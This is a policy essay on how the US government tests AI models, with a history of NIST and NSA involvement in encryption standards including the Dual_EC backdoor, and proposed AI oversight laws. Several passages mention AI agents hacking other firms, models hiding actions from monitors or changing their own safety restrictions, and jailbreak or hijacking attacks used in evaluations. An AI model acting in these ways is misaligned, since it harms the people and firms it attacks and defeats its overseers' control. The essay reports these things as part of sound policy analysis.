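Lutnick introduced the 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a politician's conclusion, and much of it does not follow from the scores. A model can trail GPT-5 at programming without being dangerous to use. His language also became associated with the research. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) said the report itself described Chinese models as adversary AI.

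The later evaluations dropped this tone, and their findings did not always suit the administration. In 2025 the center had found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar work. By May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American rival on price, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 published hijacking attacks had worked on the Chinese model, although it was still easier to attack than the closed American models and answered more sensitive questions about biology. These results suggest that the center was not looking only for bad news about Chinese companies.

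The center calculates how far behind a model is by treating benchmarks like a school exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). The center finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the center put DeepSeek eight months behind.

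### How a fair-looking test can favor one side

The choice of tasks matters most. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks in the V4 evaluation, GPT-5.5 averaged 94 percent and DeepSeek 91. On the four that tested hacking, software engineering and abstract reasoning, they averaged 77 and 49. DeepSeek, using benchmarks it had selected, reported that V4 was level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced. There is a sensible reason to include the harder tests, though, since nearly every model now does well on the mathematics.

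Even the language of the questions can change how censored a model appears. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points. In English it agreed with 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. An official could truthfully call the same model heavily censored or nearly uncensored, depending on which language's results they reported.

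Whether a Chinese model leads or trails can depend on which American models it is compared with. The center's 2025 evaluations included both closed American models and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Open models are a natural comparison for DeepSeek and Kimi, which are also open, because a business that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot download GPT-5. The center published scores for all of them on eight benchmarks, so anyone can count how often the Chinese models came out ahead.

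| | Ahead of GPT-5 | Ahead of Claude Opus 4 | Ahead of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Some of these margins are under one point, and both Chinese models trailed gpt-oss on at least one hacking benchmark. Still, Lutnick's claim that "DeepSeek trails far behind" fits the first column much better than the third. The center deserves credit for publishing the scores on which this objection is based.

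The way testers set up each model also affects its scores. For the GLM-5.2 report, the center measured the abilities of American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters that block requests, switched off because refusals would have lowered their scores. It then measured their safety with the safeguards on. Each choice is reasonable, since the first test shows the most a model can do and the second shows what the public gets. But the public can't buy a version of GPT-5.5 that has both the ability score and the safety score. The Chinese models ran without such filters in both tests, as they would for a business that downloaded them and added none.

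Testers can also put more or less effort into drawing out a model's abilities. On the mathematics questions, the center used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It used the settings the Chinese developers recommended and checked that it could reproduce some of their published results, as a fair tester would. But it also cut off software agents after a fixed amount of text, which could lower the score of a model that needs more text to finish a task. Scores can also differ between two honest runs. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in the center's own report and 24 percent in the joint report with Britain that same month.

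In that joint report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, ten attempts would all fail about 35 percent of the time, while thirty would all fail only about 4 percent of the time. An official could therefore make a model look harmless by stopping early or dangerous by running more attempts.

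The pass mark works in much the same way. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 counts as dangerous if a model only has to complete the attack once, but not if it has to reach step 20 on average. The center's reports on Chinese models do not set a pass mark, but the secret framework for reviewing new models needs some kind of threshold to decide which models it covers. If officials set that threshold after seeing the scores, they can include or exclude any company they like.

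The timing of a result affects its influence, even when the result is right. The Kimi K3 report came out on 23 July, a week after the model, while the administration was arguing over whether to restrict Chinese AI. Straight Arrow News reported that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition. The testers may have worked quickly because Moonshot was about to let people download the model. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed the best American models overall. But the speed limited the testing, and the center based K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and called the findings preliminary. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, found K3 ahead of the leading American models at some other work, such as designing the visible part of websites.

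The date on a document doesn't always show when the testers reached a conclusion. The cover of the GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, but the text includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the center must have held or changed the report after the cover date, perhaps only to update that figure.

### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone with enough computing power can check much of what the center says about Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 are free to download, and several of the benchmarks are public, including ExploitBench and the center's own set of 285 hacking puzzles. Rerunning the puzzles on DeepSeek V4 would be useful because the center estimated the model's score of 32 percent from only some of them.

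The private tests are harder to check. One asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on it and DeepSeek V4 scored 44, while on a well-known public software test they scored 81 and 74. The center keeps the tasks secret so that companies cannot train their models on the answers. The wider gap on the private test could be more accurate, if DeepSeek's model had seen the public tasks in training, or it could be misleading, if the private tasks happen to suit American models. Outsiders can't tell which. The hijacking tests and the malicious requests are private too.

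Outsiders also cannot rerun the American half of the comparison, because the versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude on sale have safeguards that lead them to refuse hacking tasks. The government's testers did not face those refusals. An independent laboratory could therefore confirm DeepSeek's score and still not know whether its gap with the American models is real. Britain's institute took part in the Kimi K3 evaluation, and because it does not answer to Trump or Lutnick, its involvement adds more credibility than a second American agency's would.

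## Encryption standards: a security agency with its own interest in the result

NIST, the federal laboratory that houses the AI testing center, also writes encryption standards. Federal agencies follow them to protect unclassified data, and many companies around the world have adopted them. A 2002 law requires NIST to consult other agencies on this work, including the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST says the purpose is to coordinate and to avoid conflicting standards.

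The NSA protects American government systems, and it also intercepts and decodes foreign communications. Its codebreakers would benefit if the rest of the world used encryption with a flaw that only they knew about. A broadcasting regulator can do little with a license except grant or refuse it, but the NSA can exploit a flaw in the encryption it is checking. This conflict of interest exists under every president. The agency also knows more about codes than almost anyone else, so NIST could not easily set encryption standards without its help.

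### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and 1974 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for proposals for encrypting unclassified government data. Few people responded. With the NSA's help, the bureau judged IBM's entry the best, and in 1977 that design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outside scientists were suspicious of two of its features.

A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. Keys in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) have 56 bits (binary digits), while IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used 128. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology and a panel of outside experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten writes that the proposal for DES started at 64 bits and that the NSA argued for the cut to 56. Each extra bit doubles the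 number of possible keys, so trying every 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long as trying every 56-bit key.

The other feature was a set of eight tables, known as S-boxes, that scramble the message. Nobody had published the reasons for the numbers in them, and critics feared that the NSA had hidden a shortcut in them for breaking the encryption.

The Senate intelligence committee's staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped with the cipher's tables, but had not tampered with the design. The committee also investigated a letter warning engineers that publishing work on codes might break export rules. Newspapers had alleged that its author worked for the NSA and that the agency was trying to scare researchers, but the committee found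 that he had written it on his own initiative.

IBM's reasons for the design of the tables stayed secret until one of the designers explained them. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) wrote that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful unpublished attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the victim's machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes each piece of a message with part of the key, then looks the result up in a table. Because both messages are mixed with the same key, the difference between them doesn't change, just as two people's difference in height stays the same if they stand on the same platform. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the table. If the table usually turns it into one particular output difference, she can follow the pattern through the cipher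 and work back to the key.

IBM chose tables in which a given input difference leads to any one output difference at most a quarter of the time. A pattern that has to last for 12 of the cipher's 16 rounds passes through about 19 tables, so by a rough calculation it survives at most once in 275 billion (4^19) attempts. Other design rules lowered the odds further. To break DES this way, an attacker would have to choose about 160 trillion messages and get the victim's machine to encrypt them.

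Coppersmith had an interest in defending tables he had helped design, but the estimate of 160 trillion came from Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers who had no part in DES and had published the attack themselves. After talks with the NSA, IBM had kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. That was a real reason for secrecy, but outsiders could not tell it apart from hiding a back door.

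The critics were right that the DES key was too short. At a government workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 someone could build a machine for $72 million that would try every DES key within a day. The same machine would have needed 256 days for a 64-bit key. Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. They were probably right too, but the government kept using it for much longer. In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

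The NSA's motive for wanting a shorter key is still unproven. Felten knew of no technical justification, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast, and NIST had no written record of the decision. He thought the shorter key might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. But the NSA also recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES to transfer money, which would have been reckless if it expected criminals to break the cipher soon. A cipher with no shortcuts and a short key would have suited both of the NSA's jobs, because in the 1970s only organizations with millions of dollars to spend could hope to break it, though these included the Soviet Union.

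### A generator with unexplained constants

Encryption depends on random numbers, because a key that an attacker can predict protects nothing. Computers usually make these numbers with a generator, a formula that starts from a secret number (its state) and produces a long series of numbers that look random. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

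Dual_EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step the generator computes a secret number, r. It multiplies Q by r to get its output, which outsiders may see, and P by r to get its next state, which must stay secret.

Ordinary numbers can illustrate how the cheating could work. Suppose someone writing the standard picks 7 for Q and secretly multiplies it by 5 to get 35 for P. Your generator uses 12 for r, so it outputs 12 × 7 = 84. The writer multiplies that output by 5 and gets 420, which is your generator's next state because 12 × 35 is also 420. Without learning r, the writer can now work out everything the generator will produce, including your keys.

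With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 5 by dividing 35 by 7. On the curve, multiplying is easy but nobody has published a practical way to divide, so only someone who chose the two constants together would know the number connecting them. The generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but this adds little protection because an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave the public warning at a conference in August 2007. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they pointed out that a connecting number always exists and that the standard did not explain where Q came from. This did not prove that anyone knew the number. According to a quotation in *Dual_EC_DRBG Back Door?* (2007), a post on the blog A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude, someone who knew it would need only 32 bytes of output,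 which a single secure web connection could reveal. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances and noted that it was also too slow for anyone to choose it willingly.

NIST replied to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator. But it had known about the problem for two years. NIST and the NSA both sat on the private standards committee that had first worked on Dual_EC, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* traces the issue to one of the committee's meetings. In 2006 other researchers had shown that the generator's output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits of each output would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

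NIST added a method for users to generate their own constants, but any product that included Dual_EC had to support the original ones to get NIST's certification. More than 50 certified products or components contained the generator. Reuters later found that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in its software, according to Techdirt's *Security Researchers Find RSA Even More Completely Compromised By The NSA* (2014). RSA denied trying to weaken its products.

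In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and later removed the generator from the standard.

The documents show that the NSA had such a program, but nobody has published Dual_EC's connecting number. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the agency had planted a back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another member of the panel, wrote that as far as he knew the allegations remained unconfirmed. The suspicion is much stronger than it ever was over the DES tables, because the agency had a documented intention, supplied the constants and argued against the change that would have made them harmless.

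Felten thought NIST had acted in good faith and trusted the NSA too much. *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the generator, goes further and describes the NSA as controlling NIST during the process. NIST's own staff told the panel they had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

### What the reviewers recommended

The 2014 review concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to judge it and "reject it when warranted", which required more cryptographers of its own. When NIST adopted Dual_EC, nobody on its staff had expertise in the kind of curve the generator used. The committee also told managers to review NIST's duty to consult the NSA and to request changes where that duty interfered with independent decisions.

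Vint Cerf, a Google vice president on the panel, wrote that NIST must not be subject to any kind of veto by the NSA. A 1989 agreement between the agencies had come close to giving the NSA one. If they disagreed about a security technique, either could take the dispute as high as the president, and NIST could not act on the technique until the dispute was settled. The agencies dropped that provision in 2010.

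The panel itself depended on the NSA's cooperation. NIST could not give the outside experts its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, and nobody from the NSA attended the panel's main meeting.

### The open competition of 1997 to 2000

NIST already had a better method, which Cerf called a prime example of an open process. In January 1997 it announced plans to replace DES with an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked the public to comment on the rules before it set them. The requirements it published that September called for entries to accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits and for the winner to be royalty-free worldwide. NIST said it would judge security first, then cost and practical qualities such as simplicity.

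Fifteen designs qualified, from countries including Australia, Costa Rica, Japan and South Korea. NIST then invited everyone to attack them. The entrants had the best reason to do so, since breaking a rival's cipher improved their own chances. On the day Deutsche Telekom presented its design at the first conference, other cryptographers found an attack on it. NIST cut the list to five in 1999, after two conferences, and held a third before choosing a winner.

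In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It passed over designs from IBM, which had created DES, and from RSA's research laboratory. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough, so an agency biased toward American companies could easily have justified choosing one of those two. Schneier, whose team had also reached the final, praised the process after losing.

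The NSA advised NIST during the AES competition. It tested the finalists' hardware performance and told NIST that all of them were adequate for unclassified data, but it supplied no secret part of the design. Daemen and Rijmen had published the formula behind their table, so nobody had to take the numbers on trust as people had with DES. An open contest still can't rule out an attack known only to a secret agency, and with DES the public had been about 16 years behind. But it does stop a dishonest adviser from planting a weakness through constants that nobody else can explain.

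NIST issued the final standard in November 2001, almost five years after announcing the project. In the meantime, anyone who needed strong encryption had to use clumsier methods, such as running DES three times.

### Testing AI in the open

Published criteria carry over to AI easily, because officials can announce a pass mark and still keep the test questions secret. Equal treatment of foreign and domestic entries also carries over, as long as testers publish the results for both.

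Open attack is harder to copy for AI. Nobody relied on the Deutsche Telekom cipher when its flaws became public, so no one was harmed. A published jailbreak for a chatbot that millions of people already use could help someone break into a hospital's computers the same day. Some test questions are also dangerous because a good answer would explain how to make a weapon. Testers can avoid part of this problem by attacking a model before its release and publishing their methods once the company has fixed the flaws. But publication may never be safe if the method works on every company's models or the model's weights are already public.

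Outsiders also cannot examine an unreleased AI model as they could a candidate cipher, which anyone could run on a home computer. And no company would wait five years for a verdict on a model that its competitors will overtake within one. A competition would work better for choosing the test than for judging the models. Rival groups could propose ways to measure a model's hacking ability and try to fool each other's methods, using older, public models. Officials could then quickly apply the winning method to each new model, with fresh questions that they keep secret.

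The United States has instead let the director of the NSA decide which models the June order covers. The agency has the same two interests here as in encryption, since a model that finds flaws in software could help it break into foreign systems as well as protect American ones. While a review keeps the model from the public, the NSA may be able to use flaws that others cannot yet find. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision.

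VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it as smart and proactive. He argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models by attacking them. That may be true, and it is why others have to ask the agency for help, but NIST deferred to the NSA over Dual_EC for the same reason.

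### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet, though not in the newer ones. They saw no immediate threat. VandeHei says the companies have not cracked the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

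The NSA had also asked the two companies to pause this research and to limit further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research, and it is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

Neither the officials nor the companies named the methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) had to infer from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful source of technical information, while NIST had issued only one short statement that named no algorithms.

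The NSA's history gave people reason to distrust it. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, predicted that AI would expose the agency's back doors if it had not already. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for his proposal to stop NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA about altering cryptographic standards, but the final bill left it out, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026).

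Massie's theory has some basis. The NSA supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for calculating NIST's widely used curves, including P-256. Felten explained in 2014 that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a million seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve. NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried. There was no evidence that the NSA had cheated, and no researcher had found a large class of weak curves.

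But Valsorda thinks the new weakness also affects Curve25519, which the academic Daniel Bernstein designed without the NSA. If Valsorda is right, the seeds cannot be the cause, because the flaw would affect curves of that size generally.

The NSA may still have known about such a flaw and kept it for its own use. Soghoian says that only people with access to classified information can tell. The agency's warning is weak evidence that it did not know, since a codebreaker gains nothing by telling everyone to switch to stronger encryption. But once two companies had found the weakness, the NSA could no longer expect to be the only one exploiting it, so it would have had reason to give the warning whether or not it had already known. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called the discovery new and valid, but his center is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart,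 and so has a similar conflict of interest.

Outsiders had much more information about another result that week. Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and independent cryptographers quickly assessed it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that they concluded the attack it described would take more computing than attacks already known. Their assessment also supports the NSA's advice to switch to those standards, without anyone having to trust the agency. Some caution remains reasonable because the new algorithms are all relatively young, as Schneier (2026) points out in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

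There is a good case for keeping the details of the other discovery secret for now, because banks and hospitals need time to replace their encryption, and spies are already storing encrypted messages to read later. But this secret will probably not last as long as IBM's, since two companies have already independently found weaknesses. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in any decision to keep such a flaw secret. The government has a process for deciding when to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

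## Proposals for AI review that depends less on the government's good faith

An open competition like NIST's would be too slow for judging each new AI model. Lawmakers and companies have proposed faster arrangements. One way to assess each proposal is to ask whether its supporters would still want it if their opponents were in charge.

American politicians will soon have to answer this question. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They take control in January 2027, while President Trump stays in office until 2029. With every member voting, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override his veto. Any AI law passed in the next two years will therefore need either his signature or substantial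 Republican support, and his appointees would be the first to use it.

### Emergency orders with deadlines and appeals

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, giving the company 90 minutes' notice and no specific reasons. Two bipartisan bills from July would give such orders a basis in statute.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means a present or approaching danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and let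 the homeland security secretary order them to do so. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office points out that no law now guarantees that the companies can do this.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What allows an order | A forecast of catastrophe | An incident that has already happened |
| How long it lasts | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
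| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition, with a decision within 5 days |
| Court review | After a final order, with a narrow exception | Petition within 60 days |
| Who learns of it | Congress within 3 days, and the public if the order becomes final | Congress, and the model's users |

Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must state the problem and what would end the restriction, so Anthropic would have known both in June. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary would have had to show adequate evidence.

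Under the bill, Anthropic still might not have reached a judge. The June controls lasted 18 days, while a provisional order can last 45, and no court could review such an order until the secretary made it final. A secretary who wanted to spoil a rival's launch could issue a provisional order and let it lapse, although he could not issue another on the same facts. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but does not mention claims that a particular order punished a company for its speech. A court might hear such a claim anyway, since judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims. There is a case for delaying review, because a judge who suspended an order on the first day of a real emergency could do great harm.

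The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident has happened, a requirement that is harder to abuse than a forecast. The Act also excludes incidents during structured testing, so the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would probably not have counted. But its list of incidents is broad, including a model hiding an action from its monitors or changing its own safety restrictions without permission. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that agents from several AI companies had hacked into other firms in recent months. If several companies qualified at once, the secretary could act against only the one he disliked. His order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but he would not have to treat the other companies the same way.

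The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. A company could try to argue that its model adds no danger because rival models give the same help, as Anthropic argued in June. The bill excludes harm from information available elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. Its procedure for orders does not require the secretary to say which comparable models he considered, though adding that requirement would take only a sentence.

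The bill's most valuable provision may be the one that makes its procedure exclusive. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over an attempt. The provision also covers "conditioning" a release, so it might apply to requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But it covers only restrictions based on that risk. If a secretary cited foreign access to a model, or the Pentagon cited an unreliable supplier, the government could say that the provision did not apply, and the company would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

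The Center for American Progress would close this gap by applying its proposed safeguards, such as disclosure and court review, "regardless of the authority used". It also suggests a congressional override, but the president could veto this reversal of his own order, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such overrides must go to him for signature. Further right, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies, because that power endangers free expression.

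Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and no statute will entirely change that. The FRONTIER Act would let a court set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Judicial review would still force officials to produce their evidence, as it did in the Pentagon case.

Publishing an order that describes exactly how to break a model's safeguards could help attackers. The bill lets the secretary black out such details if he describes and justifies what he removed, which seems a reasonable compromise. He must also apply his own published testing methods before making a final order, but the bill's section on orders does not require him to publish any.

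Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, proposed giving this power to Trump's commerce secretary, and a Democrat might inherit it in 2029. This is a good sign that they wrote the July bill with political opponents in mind.

### What Congress can do after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from politics by forbidding the president to fire them without a good reason. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that practice on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. Trump had fired the commission's last two Democrats in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Two days after the ruling, the commission published its draft policy on hidden bias in AI.

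The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, whom voters can hold responsible for how officials use it. It also doubted that a regulator free of the president is really independent, because such regulators often end up more obedient to Congress. The record of the airline board, an independent agency, gives that doubt some support.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court temporarily kept a Fed governor in office because the president had not given her notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the Fed's unusual history, which a new AI agency would not share.

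An agency that could block AI models would enforce the law against private companies, which the Supreme Court treats as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what Congress can still do, such as requiring a minimum number of members, a supermajority vote or Senate confirmation. For example, an AI board could have five members, three from the president's party, and need four votes to restrict a model. If the president fired the two opposition members, the other three could not restrict any model, so the firings would not help a president who wanted to punish a company. But the board would also be unable to act in a real emergency, and a president who wanted no AI rules could disable it the same way.

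Congress could also put the testers under its own control. HR Dive quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". GAO, which audited the FDA's decision on Plan B, already works for Congress. A similar body could test models and publish the results without White House approval. It could not order a model off the market, though, and forcing companies to hand over models might count as executive power. Both parties would also have to accept that the body would answer to a Democratic Congress from January and to a Republican one after some later election.

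The Court left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. The FRONTIER Act would create one such official, an under secretary for AI security. Protecting that official would not prevent a political restriction, though, because the commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could act without their agreement.

### Private verifiers

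The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the routine checking to private verifiers licensed by the government. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these verifiers. The verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophe. The company would publish a redacted copy of each assessment.

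In 2025, California legislators considered a related bill, SB 813, that would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier instead. A victim could sue it only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. That would encourage firms to become verifiers, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

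Private assessments would make political interference easier to see. An official who wanted to hold back a critic's model would often have to contradict a signed report by someone he did not employ, much as the FDA's Steven Galson had to contradict his staff's reviews of Plan B.

The verifier's independence from the company is less certain. Only a handful of companies would be big enough to need a verifier, so a small one might not survive losing a single client. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and requires GAO to check this every year. For now, evaluators depend on companies even for access to models. Hatheway notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, while groups without such a relationship often cannot get full access. A company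 can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act would legally require companies to provide access. Hatheway would go further and set up research institutes at universities and nonprofits, funded by government and philanthropy. These institutes would depend less on the companies, but politicians could threaten their funding.

The verifiers would also depend on whoever licensed them. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had assessed failed the standard and it had not warned of the problem. Because that standard weighs benefits against risks, an official with a grudge could decide that a verifier had been too generous to one company, and the other verifiers would notice. The under secretary could also order extra assessments of a single company, for example to confirm earlier findings.

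Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump officials distrusted many AI evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally want to slow AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A Republican under secretary might refuse licenses to groups with ties to effective altruism, and a Democratic one might refuse a verifier founded by Trump donors. Either way, officials would be vetting the testers' interests instead of the developers'.

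### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board is to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

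Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit points out that it does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Democratic senator Mark Warner responded that Trump was unserious about AI's risks.

On 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors.

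The accord gives officials no new power over a model's release, so it is hard to misuse directly, but it is also easy to ignore. Its four steps send the auditor's findings to the company's board rather than to the public, and recent events at Nvidia show how a president can influence directors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. According to Lau and colleagues, the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, then reversed its position by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The dispute was not about AI safety, but a board that yields to the president on its choice of chief executive might also yield on its choice of auditor.

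The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. If Congress did that, six established companies would have drafted rules for their future competitors. This is the clearest way the accord could lead to regulatory capture, though a law could exempt small firms, as California's SB 53 does.

Democrats could probably live with the accord under a president of either party, because it commits companies to so little. The accord is voluntary, but companies may find it hard to refuse. Anthropic's chief executive signed while the company was still fighting the administration in court. He may have signed gladly, since Anthropic had already committed to independent evaluators, but declining would have been awkward.

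### Suing after the harm

Under liability law, injured people sue, and a judge or jury decides whether the company is responsible for harm that has already happened, so no official has the power to approve a model. Senator Josh Hawley suggested this for AI in 2023, and the R Street Institute's Adam Thierer also prefers regulations that apply generally. A House draft from June 2026 would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws aimed specifically at AI development but left ordinary lawsuits available, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

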